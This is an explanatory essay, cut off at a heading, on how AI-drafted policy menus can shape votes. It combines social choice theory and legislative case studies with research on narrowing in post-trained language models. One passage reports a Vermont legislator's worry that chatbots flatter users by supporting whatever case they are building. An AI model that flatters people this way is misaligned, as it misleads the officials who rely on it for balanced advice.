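# Agenda-Setting Power in AI-Generated Policy Menus

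## What an AI-generated policy menu is and who controls it

Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which options people vote on, in what form and in what order. Whoever holds it, the agenda setter, can change a result even when everyone votes freely and the votes are counted correctly. A policy menu is the set of options people vote on, including the option of changing nothing. The ratifier is the legislature or electorate whose vote gives one of those options legal force. Most of what scholars know about agenda-setting power concerns human agenda setters, such as committee chairs and cabinets. Much of it comes from social choice theory, the study of how voting rules and other procedures turn many people's preferences into one decision.

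A policy menu is AI-generated when an AI system writes some or all of its options. Today that system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text. Legislatures and government agencies have begun using these models to draft laws and rules.

### A bill from Kazakhstan

In November 2026 Dinara Zakiyeva, deputy speaker of Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, presented a draft law on children's digital and information security. Deputies had prepared it with AI-Quryltai, the parliament's own AI platform, and she called it the first bill of its kind. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the platform assessed the dangers children face online, using citizens' appeals, the worries of parents and experts, and foreign practice. Its legal model, built on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, then helped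 to draft the text and flag possible contradictions. The resulting package contained more than 120 amendments.

The package would require platforms to label apps and games, and children could not open any product that lacked a label or had not passed verification. Kazpravda.kz's *В Казахстане изменили правила для онлайн-игр и маркетплейсов* adds that a state body would do the verifying and that children would receive photo identity cards. Profit.kz's *Председателю МПС Милтону Дику презентовали платформу AI-Quryltai* also reports that people could, from the age of 18, require platforms to remove childhood images of them, and that beauty contests featuring children would have to meet new requirements. A deputy who wants the labels without the identity cards will first have to get the bill amended.

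People chose the bill's subject. It is one of three bills that deputies drafted to carry out "Children of Kazakhstan", a policy paper the state adopted on the president's instruction, as BAQ.KZ's *Қазақстанда жасанды интеллект көмегімен алғаш рет заң жобасы әзірленді* explains. The drafting deputies also reviewed and reworked every proposal from the platform, with help from lawyers and security experts. The bill now goes to the government for its opinion and then to a working group in the Qurultay. It is not in force, and the deputies decide whether to pass it.

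Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, concludes that AI does not determine the content of policy. That is a fair description of who decides, but it leaves open how much the first draft settled, because a deputy reviewing 120 amendments can strike or improve them far more easily than notice one that is missing. The announcements give a single total, without a count of the amendments that deputies added, dropped or rewrote. They also come from Smyshlyayeva and the bill's co-author, who both have an interest in the project's success.

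The platform is still in pilot testing, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. Its planned uses range from analysing public problems to monitoring court decisions. The assessment and drafting have been done, but modelling a law's consequences is still only planned.

### Other uses, documented and announced

The best-known case in the United States is the Department of Transportation. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model, citing department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel wanted to get from idea to finished draft in 30 days and told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of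 a proposed rule, but one person present recalled that the actual regulatory text was missing. A staff member briefed on the matter said that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Virginia's review is better documented. In July 2025 its governor ordered an AI review of all state regulations and the guidance documents that explain them. The tool was meant to flag conflicts with statutes, find redundancies and suggest shorter wording, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), a vendor scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website, and the tool suggested cutting most of them by 10% to 50%. Agencies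 had begun to act on the suggestions when the governor's term ended, and many told the Office of Regulatory Management they had run out of time.

AI contributed little to the report's headline figure, a 49.69% cut in the words of guidance documents. Agencies had already cut 47.9% when the governor signed the order, and the office attributes almost all of the total to the removal of whole documents. Over the same months, the reduction in regulatory requirements grew from 26.8% to 35.7%, but the office does not estimate how much of that change was due to the tool. The next governor has since set out procedures for reviewing regulations in *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026).

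In a smaller example that comes closer to generating options, a model helped put an option in front of a legislator, who did the rest of the work herself. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, used language models to look at how other states protect the personal data they hold. The search turned up a State Information Practices Act. She told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, that she consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's law.

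Most other parliamentary uses of AI are further from generating policy menus. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mostly covers tools that sort or summarise amendments and consultation replies. New Zealand's drafting office has tested a model on explanatory notes, which accompany a bill but do not change it. More ambitious uses are still only planned. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would set up a yearly AI search for outdated federal rules, though each agency could ignore the findings. Эксперт's *В парламенте Казахстана рассказали о разработанном с помощью ИИ законопроекте* reports that the chair of a committee in Russia's State Duma has said the committee will acquire an AI agent to work on all legislative initiatives.

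In none of these cases did a ratifier hold a binding vote on a complete menu written by an AI system, and such menus are still rare. In the American cases, agencies decide what becomes of the draft rather than a legislature or electorate, and the Kazakh bill has yet to reach a vote. Much of the analysis of AI-generated menus therefore has to be based on research on human agenda setters.

Some of the research on agenda setting applies directly to AI-generated menus. Theorems about how far a menu can change a result depend only on the voters' preferences, the options and the voting rule, so they hold no matter who or what wrote the options. Predictions about what an agenda setter will do apply less well, because the standard models assume a setter with a goal and a good knowledge of the voters, and a language model may have neither.

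### Three voters and three options

A small example shows how the menu can decide the result. Suppose that a committee of three must decide how to protect children from harmful apps. It could leave the law unchanged, require labels on apps, or block every app without a label. These options run from lenient to strict, and the members rank them like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
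|---|---|---|---|
| Aigul | no change | labels | blocking |
| Bolat | labels | blocking | no change |
| Dana | blocking | labels | no change |

Bolat is the median voter, with as many voters on one side of him as on the other. Aigul wants a more lenient law than he does, and Dana wants a stricter one. The majority relation lists which option would beat which in a two-way vote. Here, every two-way vote is decided by two votes to one. Labels beat both no change (Bolat and Dana against Aigul) and blocking (Aigul and Bolat against Dana). Blocking beats no change (Bolat and Dana against Aigul).

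Labels beat each of the other options, which makes them the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French thinker who studied majority voting. They win because they are the favourite of Bolat, the median voter. When the options lie on one scale, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their own favourite in either direction, the median voter's favourite cannot lose a two-way vote. The median voter and everyone on the lenient side prefer it to anything stricter, just as the median voter and everyone on the strict side prefer it to anything more lenient.

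If all three options are on the menu and the committee votes on them two at a time, labels win whatever the order of the votes. Now suppose someone drops labels before the meeting. The committee chooses between no change and blocking, and blocking wins by two to one. Without anyone lying or miscounting, the committee has adopted a law that two of its three members like less than labels.

The menu becomes even more powerful if one ranking changes. Suppose Dana decides that labels alone give parents only false comfort. She still prefers blocking, but now ranks no change second and labels last. Labels still beat blocking, and blocking still beats no change, but no change now beats labels because Aigul and Dana both prefer it. In this majority cycle, each option loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

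With these rankings any of the three options can win:

- A menu of no change and labels leaves the law as it is.
- A menu of no change and blocking produces blocking.
- A menu of all three produces labels, if the committee first votes between no change and blocking and then sets the winner against labels.

In the first version of the example, where voters choose honestly between two options at a time, an agenda setter could defeat labels only by keeping them off the menu. In the second version, with the same kind of voting, the agenda setter can defeat labels just by choosing the order of the votes.

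### Where a menu takes shape

Between a public problem and a vote there are eight points at which someone can alter the menu. Real procedures sometimes merge two of them or go back a step, but the usual order is this:

| Step | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Someone writes the instructions, data and constraints for the AI system | The official who writes the brief; the operator |
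| Generation | The system produces candidate options | The developer, through training; the operator, through settings and repeated runs |
| Shortlist | Someone cuts the candidates to a number that people can compare | The operator; the official; the model, if they ask it to rank |
| Gatekeeping | Someone stops an option from reaching a vote | The presiding body; a committee; the operator, before anyone else sees the option |
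| Fallback | A law or the proposal itself fixes which policy applies if the ratifier approves nothing | The authors of the existing law; whoever drafts the proposal |
| Wording | Someone writes the title, the question and the text | The operator, with the model's draft; the official; the presiding body, where it must approve the text |
| Recommendation | The menu marks, preselects or argues for an option | The operator; the official; the model, if they ask it for advice |
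| Order of votes | Someone decides which options meet first | The presiding body |

The operator in this table is the body that runs the AI system and writes its instructions. The developer, the company that trained the model, is usually a separate organization. The presiding body is the speaker, committee or election authority that runs the vote.

Google developed Gemini, and the US transportation department operates its own version of it. In Virginia, a state office supervised the review and a vendor ran the scans. McQue identifies the vendor as Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded in 2025. The Kazakh parliament operates its platform and also does part of a developer's work, because its records of past bills and debates are used to fine-tune the tools for legislative use.

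A developer can change a menu even if it has no interest in what the menu contains. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that sudden changes to a model, or a vendor's leverage over its customer, can change decisions where AI is central to the process. An operator that repeats last year's brief word for word may get different options because the developer has updated the model.

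A model has tendencies of its own, which should be distinguished from deliberate steering by people. Virginia's review was deliberately and openly steered. The state had set agencies a target of cutting requirements by 25%, and the governor ordered the use of the tool to find more text to cut. Given that brief, almost any model will return a menu of cuts, and the menu is unlikely to include a rule that is too weak to protect anyone. Virginians could read the announcement and object to the aim. An operator that privately told a model to leave out an option would also be steering it, as would a developer that trained a model to favour one policy. The reports on Kazakhstan, Virginia and the transportation department contain no evidence of either.

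An AI-generated menu can narrow without anyone intending it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that language models learn from existing laws, so their drafts may follow past practice where a legislator wants to depart from it. Priestley worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they will too readily support a legislator who, as is often the case, is building a case for a bill. Both remarks are informed impressions rather than measurements.

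If labels are missing from the first committee's menu, blocking wins whether an official struck them out or the model never produced them. But the cause matters for finding and correcting the fault. An auditor can read an instruction in the brief, while a model's tendency shows up only when someone runs the same brief many times or compares the model's options with a list that people drew up. A tendency can also become a form of steering, if an operator notices that a model keeps leaving out the same option and lets it continue because the result is convenient.

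## Defining the problem: how adding an issue changes the winner

A menu begins with the brief an AI system receives before it generates options. Whoever writes the brief has to say what the problem is and which criteria matter, such as cost, emissions, fairness or security. The options will then differ on those criteria, and people will use them to compare the options. Politicians faced a similar choice long before AI, because they too could change a result by adding an issue to a decision.

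### Riker's heresthetic

William Riker (1920–1993), an American political scientist who helped bring game theory into the study of politics, coined the word "heresthetic" for winning by restructuring a choice. He developed the idea in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and illustrated it with twelve stories in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986).

Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, sorts Riker's techniques into three devices. Agenda control means using power over the procedure, such as choosing the options or the order of the votes, and usually requires a privileged position. Strategic voting means voting against one's real preference to get a better final result, and any voter can try it. Manipulation of dimensions means introducing a new issue that divides the existing majority. Riker suggested that this last device may be the most common.

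Heresthetic, as Riker defined it, changes what people have to choose between and takes their wants as given, whereas persuasion changes what they want. One of his own cases shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The US government wanted to move nerve gas from Okinawa through Washington State to a depot in Oregon, and everyone expected the Senate to agree. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington, argued that the president had ignored the Senate's right to approve the underlying agreement with Japan in advance. Talking about the danger to his state would have won him few votes from other states' senators. The Senate passed his amendment to block the shipment.

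*Stuck in Escher's staircase* (Körösényi 2010) uses the case to argue that heresthetic does change preferences, because a senator who judges the shipment by a new criterion may rank the options differently. Riker's defenders can reply that the senators had always cared about the Senate's rights and only now saw a reason to apply that concern to nerve gas. On either account, Magnuson's choice of criterion changed votes without giving anyone new information about the gas.

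### One issue, then two

A numerical example removes the ambiguity by holding every preference fixed. Suppose Aigul, Bolat and Dana, the committee members from the children's apps example, now rate policies from 0 to 10 for strictness. Aigul wants 2, Bolat wants 5 and Dana wants 8. The current policy is at 5, and no alternative can beat it because Bolat is the median voter.

An official now adds a second issue, spending on online-safety lessons, also on a scale from 0 to 10. Current spending is 2, which suits Aigul and Dana, while Bolat wants 8. The official proposes a package with strictness at 3.5 and spending at 4. If both issues matter equally and each member votes for whichever policy lies nearer to their ideal point, the package wins by two votes to one:

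| Member | Ideal point | Distance to current policy (5, 2) | Distance to package (3.5, 4) | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aigul | (2, 2) | 3.00 | 2.50 | package |
| Bolat | (5, 8) | 6.00 | 4.27 | package |
| Dana | (8, 2) | 3.00 | 4.92 | current policy |

These are straight-line distances. The package is 1.5 points from Bolat's ideal on strictness and 4 points on spending, so its distance from him is √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.27.

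Strictness has fallen from 5 to 3.5 although nobody has changed their mind about it. Bolat accepts weaker rules in return for more lessons, and Aigul accepts more lessons than she wants in return for weaker rules. Either half of the package would have lost on its own, because Bolat and Dana would have voted down the weaker rules, and Aigul and Dana would have voted down the extra spending.

The result also depends on how much the second issue matters to the voters. Suppose every member multiplies the squared gap on spending by a weight *w* before adding it to the squared gap on strictness. Bolat prefers the package when 2.25 + 16*w* is less than 36*w*, or when *w* is above about 0.11. Aigul prefers it when 2.25 + 4*w* is less than 9, or when *w* is below about 1.69. The package passes when *w* is between those values.

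A policy of (4, 2) beats the package in turn, with the votes of Aigul and Dana. Current policy then beats (4, 2) with the votes of Bolat and Dana, which completes a majority cycle, so the order of the votes can decide the result. Theorems about voting order show that linking issues generally adds to an agenda setter's power.

### The Powell amendment

Riker's most closely studied case is a 1956 bill to give states federal money to build schools. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court had ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, and southern states were resisting the ruling. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

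On 5 July 1956, the House of Representatives adopted Powell's amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). Members then voted 262 to 158 against replacing the bill's contents with the administration's school programme, according to Voteview. Finally, they rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

Riker concluded that a majority had wanted school aid and that the amendment had thwarted it. One version of his account rests on a majority cycle, which three blocs with these rankings would produce if no bloc had a majority alone:

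| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of both school aid and desegregation | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats who wanted school aid | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Opponents of federal school aid | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

The original bill would pass, because the two blocs that wanted aid would unite behind it. The amended bill beats the original, because opponents of aid join the supporters of desegregation. The amended bill then fails, because southern Democrats join the opponents of aid. Political scientists call such an amendment a killer amendment. Opponents of aid need not like the amendment, and in another version of the story Riker had them voting for it strategically, to defeat the bill.

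Supporters of both aid and desegregation could have saved the bill by voting against the Powell amendment. Riker argued that their constituents would not have let them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* treats this as a matter of trust, since a member who voted against desegregation to rescue school aid would have had to explain the procedural reasoning to voters who saw only the vote.

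The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*, written while the bill was still in committee, reports Powell's argument that federal money for segregated schools would invite southern districts to evade the law and leave buildings in the wrong places once desegregation came. If Riker is right, an amendment Powell proposed for a serious purpose gave the victory to people who opposed school aid altogether.

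### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Riker's best-known and perhaps most disputed case concerns slavery. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln, a Republican, was trying to unseat Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois. Douglas wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery. The Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision of 1857 had cast doubt on that policy by denying Congress the power to ban slavery in the territories.

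When Lincoln debated Douglas at Freeport, Illinois, on 27 August, he asked whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood. Saying no would lose Douglas the Illinois voters who opposed the spread of slavery, but saying yes would anger the southern Democrats whose support he needed to become president. Douglas said yes, and explained that settlers could keep slavery out by refusing to pass local laws to protect it.

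The Illinois legislature, which then chose the state's senators, re-elected Douglas by 54 votes to 46. Two years later the Democratic Party split, and its northern and southern wings nominated rival candidates for president. Lincoln won with just under 40% of the popular vote and 180 of the 303 electoral votes, while Douglas took 12. In Riker's reading, the Democrats had usually beaten the Republicans' predecessors, chiefly the Whigs, when elections were decided on economic questions, and Lincoln won by making slavery an issue that divided the Democrats.

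The Freeport question probably did less than the story suggests. Slavery in the territories was already the main quarrel in American politics, and Douglas had given the same answer in public before. He had also enraged southern Democrats by opposing the admission of Kansas under a pro-slavery constitution, so Lincoln publicised a division that others had made. The split alone does not explain Lincoln's victory in 1860 either. If every vote against him had gone to a single opponent, he would still have won 169 electoral votes, when he needed 152. A united Democratic Party might have attracted more voters, but the votes cast do not show that the split decided the election.

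### How often the tactic works

Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, disputes Riker's cases one by one in *Democracy Defended* (2003). On school aid, his chapter *Assuming irrational actors* points out that legislators who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did so when the same issues came to a vote again in 1957. He concludes that their constituents cannot have been what stopped them in 1956.

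That is strong evidence against Riker's explanation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the amendment was dangerous, because members had no reason to vote strategically against an amendment they thought harmless. The House defeated the amendment in 1957, but *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, in the Clarence Mitchell Papers, records that the school bill died anyway when members struck out its enacting clause, so removing the issue of segregation was not enough to save school aid that year.

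The House never voted on the 1956 bill in its original form, so we don't know whether it had a majority. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990), John Gilmour (2001) and Mackie all questioned Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats had supported the bill before Powell's amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins side with Riker, based on later archival work by Lawrence Evans and colleagues. Party managers had counted likely votes in advance, and their lists had enough southern Democrats in favour, or leaning that way, for the original bill to pass easily. These counts are the best evidence available, but members who tell a party manager that they are leaning towards a bill may still vote against it.

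Even if Riker was right about the Powell amendment, researchers have found few other killer amendments. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 amendments that people had called killers in the Congresses of 1993 to 1996 and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 measures that failed on final passage, 26 of which had first gained an amendment by recorded vote. They checked whether different coalitions had formed on the amendment and on the bill, then read contemporary accounts, and identified at most five likely killers, including Powell's.

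The likely cases share several features. In 1974 the House added protections for field workers to a sugar bill, and Republicans who might have supported the original turned against it. In 1983 the House amended a spending bill to ban the use of health-benefit funds for abortion, except to save the mother's life, and the bill then lost the votes of liberal Democrats. Each new issue was easy to understand, and voters cared about it enough to watch how their representatives voted. In most cases the issue also divided the majority party.

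These searches probably underestimate the effect of added issues, because a leader who fears a killer amendment may never bring the bill to a vote. Party leaders also learned to restrict amendments, and all the likely cases date from before the mid-1980s. Since then, voting in Congress has more closely followed a single left-right scale, which accounted for 93% of vote choices by 2001–2002, according to Voteview. The main exceptions were abortion and some votes on gun control. An added issue is less likely to split a majority when almost every issue divides members the same way.

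Mackie's *Strategic voting and agenda control* notes that Riker accepted that majority cycles rarely arise unless someone contrives them. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports a survey by Adrian Van Deemen that found cycles in 9% to 10% of 265 collective choices. The distances in the committee example are correct whatever happened in 1956, so an added issue can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. But the evidence counts against Riker's belief that this happens constantly in legislatures, where members can usually anticipate an added issue and vote it down.

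### Criteria in an AI brief

Members have less chance to do that when the added issue is a criterion in a brief, because an official can add one without a vote, whereas a killer amendment needs a majority to take effect.

In the committee's original choice between no change and labels on apps, labels win with the votes of Bolat and Dana. Suppose the official now tells the AI system that every option must also let the state check a child's age reliably. The system adds photo identity cards to the labels, a combination that also appears in the Kazakh bill on children's digital security. Dana prefers this combination to plain labels. Bolat distrusts a state register of children and would rather have no law than one with cards. Aigul never wanted a law. The menu now offers no change or labels with cards, and no change wins by two to one.

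If someone had proposed the cards as an amendment to plain labels, Aigul and Bolat would have voted it down, and the labels would have become law. The criterion succeeds because it reaches the menu before any member can vote on it. The official may also be sincere. Checking a child's age is a reasonable goal, and the official may not realize that the criterion will lose Bolat's vote.

If members can amend the options, Bolat can propose removing the cards. In a referendum, voters usually have to accept or reject the text as it stands, so a criterion that splits a coalition is harder to remove.

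Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, describes two ways Riker's losers become winners. They find new options that beat the current result, or they create "new criteria for evaluating the alternatives". Riker admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A single instruction to an AI system can do both, because a new criterion changes the options the system writes and gives readers another basis for comparing them.

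Leaving out a criterion can also remove a plan from the menu. Two plans may cut emissions equally at the same total cost, while one charges households and the other charges industry. If the brief lists only cost and emissions, the plans look alike, and an operator who wants a short menu has little reason to keep both.

Changing the weight of issues can also reverse the majority between two candidates whose positions stay the same, according to research by Scott Feld, Samuel Merrill and Bernard Grofman that Kurrild-Klitgaard describes. Whoever writes the brief does not control how much voters care about each issue. But if the brief tells the system to combine scores for cost, fairness and security into a total, its weights can determine which options reach the voters.

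No list of criteria is neutral. Leaving fairness out of the brief favours people who would rather not discuss who pays, while including it may break up a coalition that agreed on everything else. The official can show the list and its weights to members on different sides before the system generates any options. In the example, Bolat would then have objected to the age-check criterion while it could still be changed by editing one sentence.

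### Separate votes as a safeguard

The oldest remedy for an unwelcome combination of issues is to make people vote on each issue separately. In the numerical example, the median voter's favourite is 5 on strictness and 2 on spending, which is current policy, so neither half of the package can pass and policy stays where it is. Some legislatures let members divide a question into parts for this reason.

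Most US state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, and many states that allow citizens to propose laws apply a similar limit to those proposals. Oregon also requires separate votes on separate amendments to its constitution. In 1996 its voters approved Measure 40, an amendment on the rights of crime victims that also changed the rules on juries and on release before trial. The Oregon Supreme Court struck it down in *Armatta v. Kitzhaber* (1998) because it made several changes to the constitution that required separate votes.

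The legislature then put much of the content back on the ballot as seven amendments. In November 1999 voters approved four of them and rejected three, including one that would have let 11 of 12 jurors convict a defendant of murder. The split result shows that approval of the package was poor evidence of support for each part of it. It cannot prove how voters would have decided separate questions in 1996, because the texts and the turnout had changed since then.

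Switzerland requires the parts of a popular initiative to change the federal constitution to have an intrinsic connection, a rule called unity of subject matter. Parliament decides whether an initiative complies. In 1995 it invalidated one that combined cuts in military spending with new uses for the money, including peace policy and social security. Supporters could reasonably say that a proposal to save money should be allowed to specify where the savings go. Parliament also had its own view of military spending, and any such rule gives power to whoever decides what counts as one subject. For example, labels and identity cards could both fall under "protecting children online", but not both under "labelling apps".

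Separate votes can also defeat a compromise that would benefit everyone. Suppose three districts each want a local project that costs 3, and they split the cost of every project equally. Each project is worth 4 to its own district and nothing to the other two, which would each pay 1 for it, so it loses two to one in a separate vote. If the districts vote on all three projects as a package, each pays 3 and gets 4, so they all gain.

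A ban on packages blocks wasteful deals as well as good ones. If each project were worth only 2.5 to its own district, two districts could still pass their two projects together without the ban. Each would gain 0.5 and the third would lose 2, so the package would cost more than it is worth.

In 2017, 59% of Swiss voters rejected a reform of company taxation. Parliament revised the reform and combined it with extra money for old-age pensions, and in 2019 two-thirds of voters approved the package. Critics said the combination breached unity of subject matter, while defenders called it a fair exchange between people who wanted different things. Because Parliament also changed the tax reform itself, the two votes do not isolate the effect of adding pensions.

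Voting separately works badly when the parts depend on each other. A member might support identity cards only if there are labels for them to enforce, but on two separate ballots she has to vote on the cards before she knows whether the labels will pass. The committee could approve the cards and reject the labels, leaving the cards with no use. A sensible rule for an AI-generated menu is therefore to separate the parts of an option unless the operator can explain why they belong together, for example because one part pays for another or makes it enforceable. Even then, separate votes cannot restore an option that the system never wrote because the brief ruled it out.

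## Generating the options: what language models leave out

An option may be missing from an AI-generated menu because of the model, the brief or what happened to the output afterwards. Plain labels on apps, the Condorcet winner in the committee's original vote, could be lost in any of these ways. The model may write that option so rarely that an official who runs the brief once never sees it. The brief may exclude it, as it did when the official required every option to check a child's age. Or a later filter may remove it after the model has written it. For example, a program that merges duplicates could fold plain labels into "labels with identity cards".

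Each cause of omission leaves different evidence. A rare option appears occasionally if the operator runs the same brief many times. An option that the brief excludes doesn't appear in repeated runs, but can appear once someone deletes the sentence that excludes it. An option removed by a filter is still in the model's raw output, though not in the list that officials received. An auditor therefore needs the brief, the raw output and the filtered list, so the operator has to save all three when generating the menu.

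### Climate and housing measures

Most of the research concerns what models rarely produce. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured how training changes the policies that models mention. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

Peter and colleagues compared post-trained models with base models rather than with human writing. They call this a cautious comparison, because a base model already reproduces only part of the range of human opinion. The comparison also does not measure how far any model departs from what experts or citizens propose.

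They tested eight families of open models: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, plus Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Apertus. From each family they took a base model, its post-trained version and a larger post-trained model. They added four low-cost models from leading developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) and ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained further on climate questions.

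The researchers asked each model to describe in one sentence the best, most efficient, most promising or recommended way to deal with climate change. They used 64 versions of this request and collected 50 answers to each version from every model, for a total of 92,800 answers. A language model picked out the key terms, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand and partly with a program that was right nearly 90% of the time. They then estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention each topic, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings.

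They repeated the exercise for poverty and homelessness with 16 models and 51,200 answers. The table gives the changes in odds. Its last column converts them into frequencies, using an invented figure of 10% for how often base models mention each topic.

| Topic | Odds after post-training, compared with base models | Share of answers, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy (large models) | 45 times as high | 83% |
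| Nuclear energy | one-seventh | 1.5% |
| Universal basic income (large models) | 27 times as high | 75% |
| Reskilling (large models) | 11 times as high | 55% |
| Landlord reform (large models) | one-twenty-second | 0.5% |
| Pension reform (large models) | one-twenty-seventh | 0.4% |

The conversion matters because the paper describes renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, when only the odds rose by that much. In the table's example, the topic appears about eight times as often.

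Alternative economic systems also became rarer, as did "socio-political approaches", a topic that includes collective action and systemic change. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical solutions. That description fits the poverty results less well, since universal basic income is hardly a technical fix. Not every model neglected nuclear power. The four models from leading developers mentioned it much more often than the open post-trained models did, and promoted carbon pricing more.

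### From fewer mentions to fewer options

Peter and colleagues infer that reliance on a few general-purpose models could concentrate agenda-setting power, because topics that fade from the models' answers may also fade from public debate and from the options policymakers consider. They take the term from media research, where agenda-setting means influencing which issues people think about. Deciding which options people vote on is a more direct power, and the experiment did not test whether the models' answers affect those decisions.

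One reason for doubt is that the researchers asked for a single sentence about the best solution, whereas someone commissioning a policy menu would ask for a list. They also ran a version in which the leading developers' models brainstormed 15 ideas and then made them bolder before giving the one-sentence answer. In the published example, the lists included carbon pricing, a ban on diesel fleets and legal liability for companies' supply chains. None of these appeared in the final sentence, which was the only part counted in the results. One example proves little, but here the request for a single answer removed options that the model had already written.

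Some of the topics are also too broad to be options. A legislature cannot enact "political will", so a fall in mentions of it does not remove an option. Landlord reform, however, is an option because a legislature can amend the law on landlords.

How likely a rare option is to reach the menu depends on the procedure. If landlord reform appears in 0.5% of answers, an official who asks once will almost certainly miss it. In 200 separate answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in 1,000 answers it is over 99%. But if the operator then keeps only the most frequent proposals, landlord reform will be left out however many answers the model gives.

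### Why training narrows the answers

Post-training usually includes preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the standard methods would produce if the training succeeded perfectly. When there are two possible answers, the probability of each is proportional to

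(probability in the earlier model) × *p*^(1/β)

where *p* is the share of people who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose the earlier model gave two answers equally often and 80% of people prefer one of them. With β at 0.1, the 4 to 1 ratio becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55 to 45 split in people's preferences becomes an 88 to 12 split in the model's answers.

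This need not hurt a compromise. Suppose that 40% of the people comparing answers most want no change, 20% want labels and 40% want blocking. Labels lie between the other two options, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Labels then win each comparison by 60 to 40, so the training favours them even though the fewest people rank them first. The danger is that these people's views may differ from the ratifier's, since developers do not choose them to represent an electorate. The formula also applies to whole answers. If people like answers that set out four options, training should make such answers more common.

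Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so a developer can control variety separately from closeness to the earlier model. In theory, one setting lets the model's answers match the 80 to 20 split. In their tests, quality fell when they increased variety too much, and a middle setting worked best. An operator who only rents access to a finished model cannot make this change.

### Are the proposals any good?

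A long list of options is of little use if the options are poor. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers on Chinese social security, removed the policy recommendations and had two models write new ones from the rest of the text. Three experts then ranked the human and AI recommendations without knowing which was which. Recommendations from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranked first on nine papers, and the human researchers' recommendations ranked first on the tenth. Those from OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked last on nine.

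The experts found DeepSeek-R1's proposals more systematic and specific than the researchers' own, but also more expensive and harder to carry out. The ranking is less clear than it appears because DeepSeek-R1 had also condensed the human recommendations into bullet points before the experts saw them. People checked that the bullet points kept the original meaning, but the researchers' arguments may have lost force. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

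The experts ranked the proposals by quality and did not measure their range, but one of the published comparisons gives an idea of it. For a paper on delivery riders, only DeepSeek-R1 proposed rewards for workers who keep up their contributions and self-service terminals at delivery stations, while only the human researchers proposed lengthening the minimum contribution period for pensions.

In *Strengthening democracy* (JeDEM, 2025), Koshy and Mordue compared the final text of three Canadian bills with recommendations that GPT-4o-mini generated from transcripts of parliamentary debates. For a bill on forced labour in supply chains, the model proposed support for victims and campaigns to educate consumers, neither of which is in the bill, but missed the bill's public registry of company reports. For a bill on emissions targets, it missed the advisory body at the centre of the scheme. Koshy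 and Mordue conclude that the model captured the political argument better than the administrative machinery.

The brief given to the model may explain some of the gaps. It set a quota of three conservative and three liberal policies based on the debate, which left no room for a seventh proposal or for anything the speakers had not raised. Speakers from four parties took part in the forced-labour debate, but the brief allowed only two labels for their ideas. Running the brief again without the quota would help show whether the quota or the model caused an omission.

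### A check with 400 proposals

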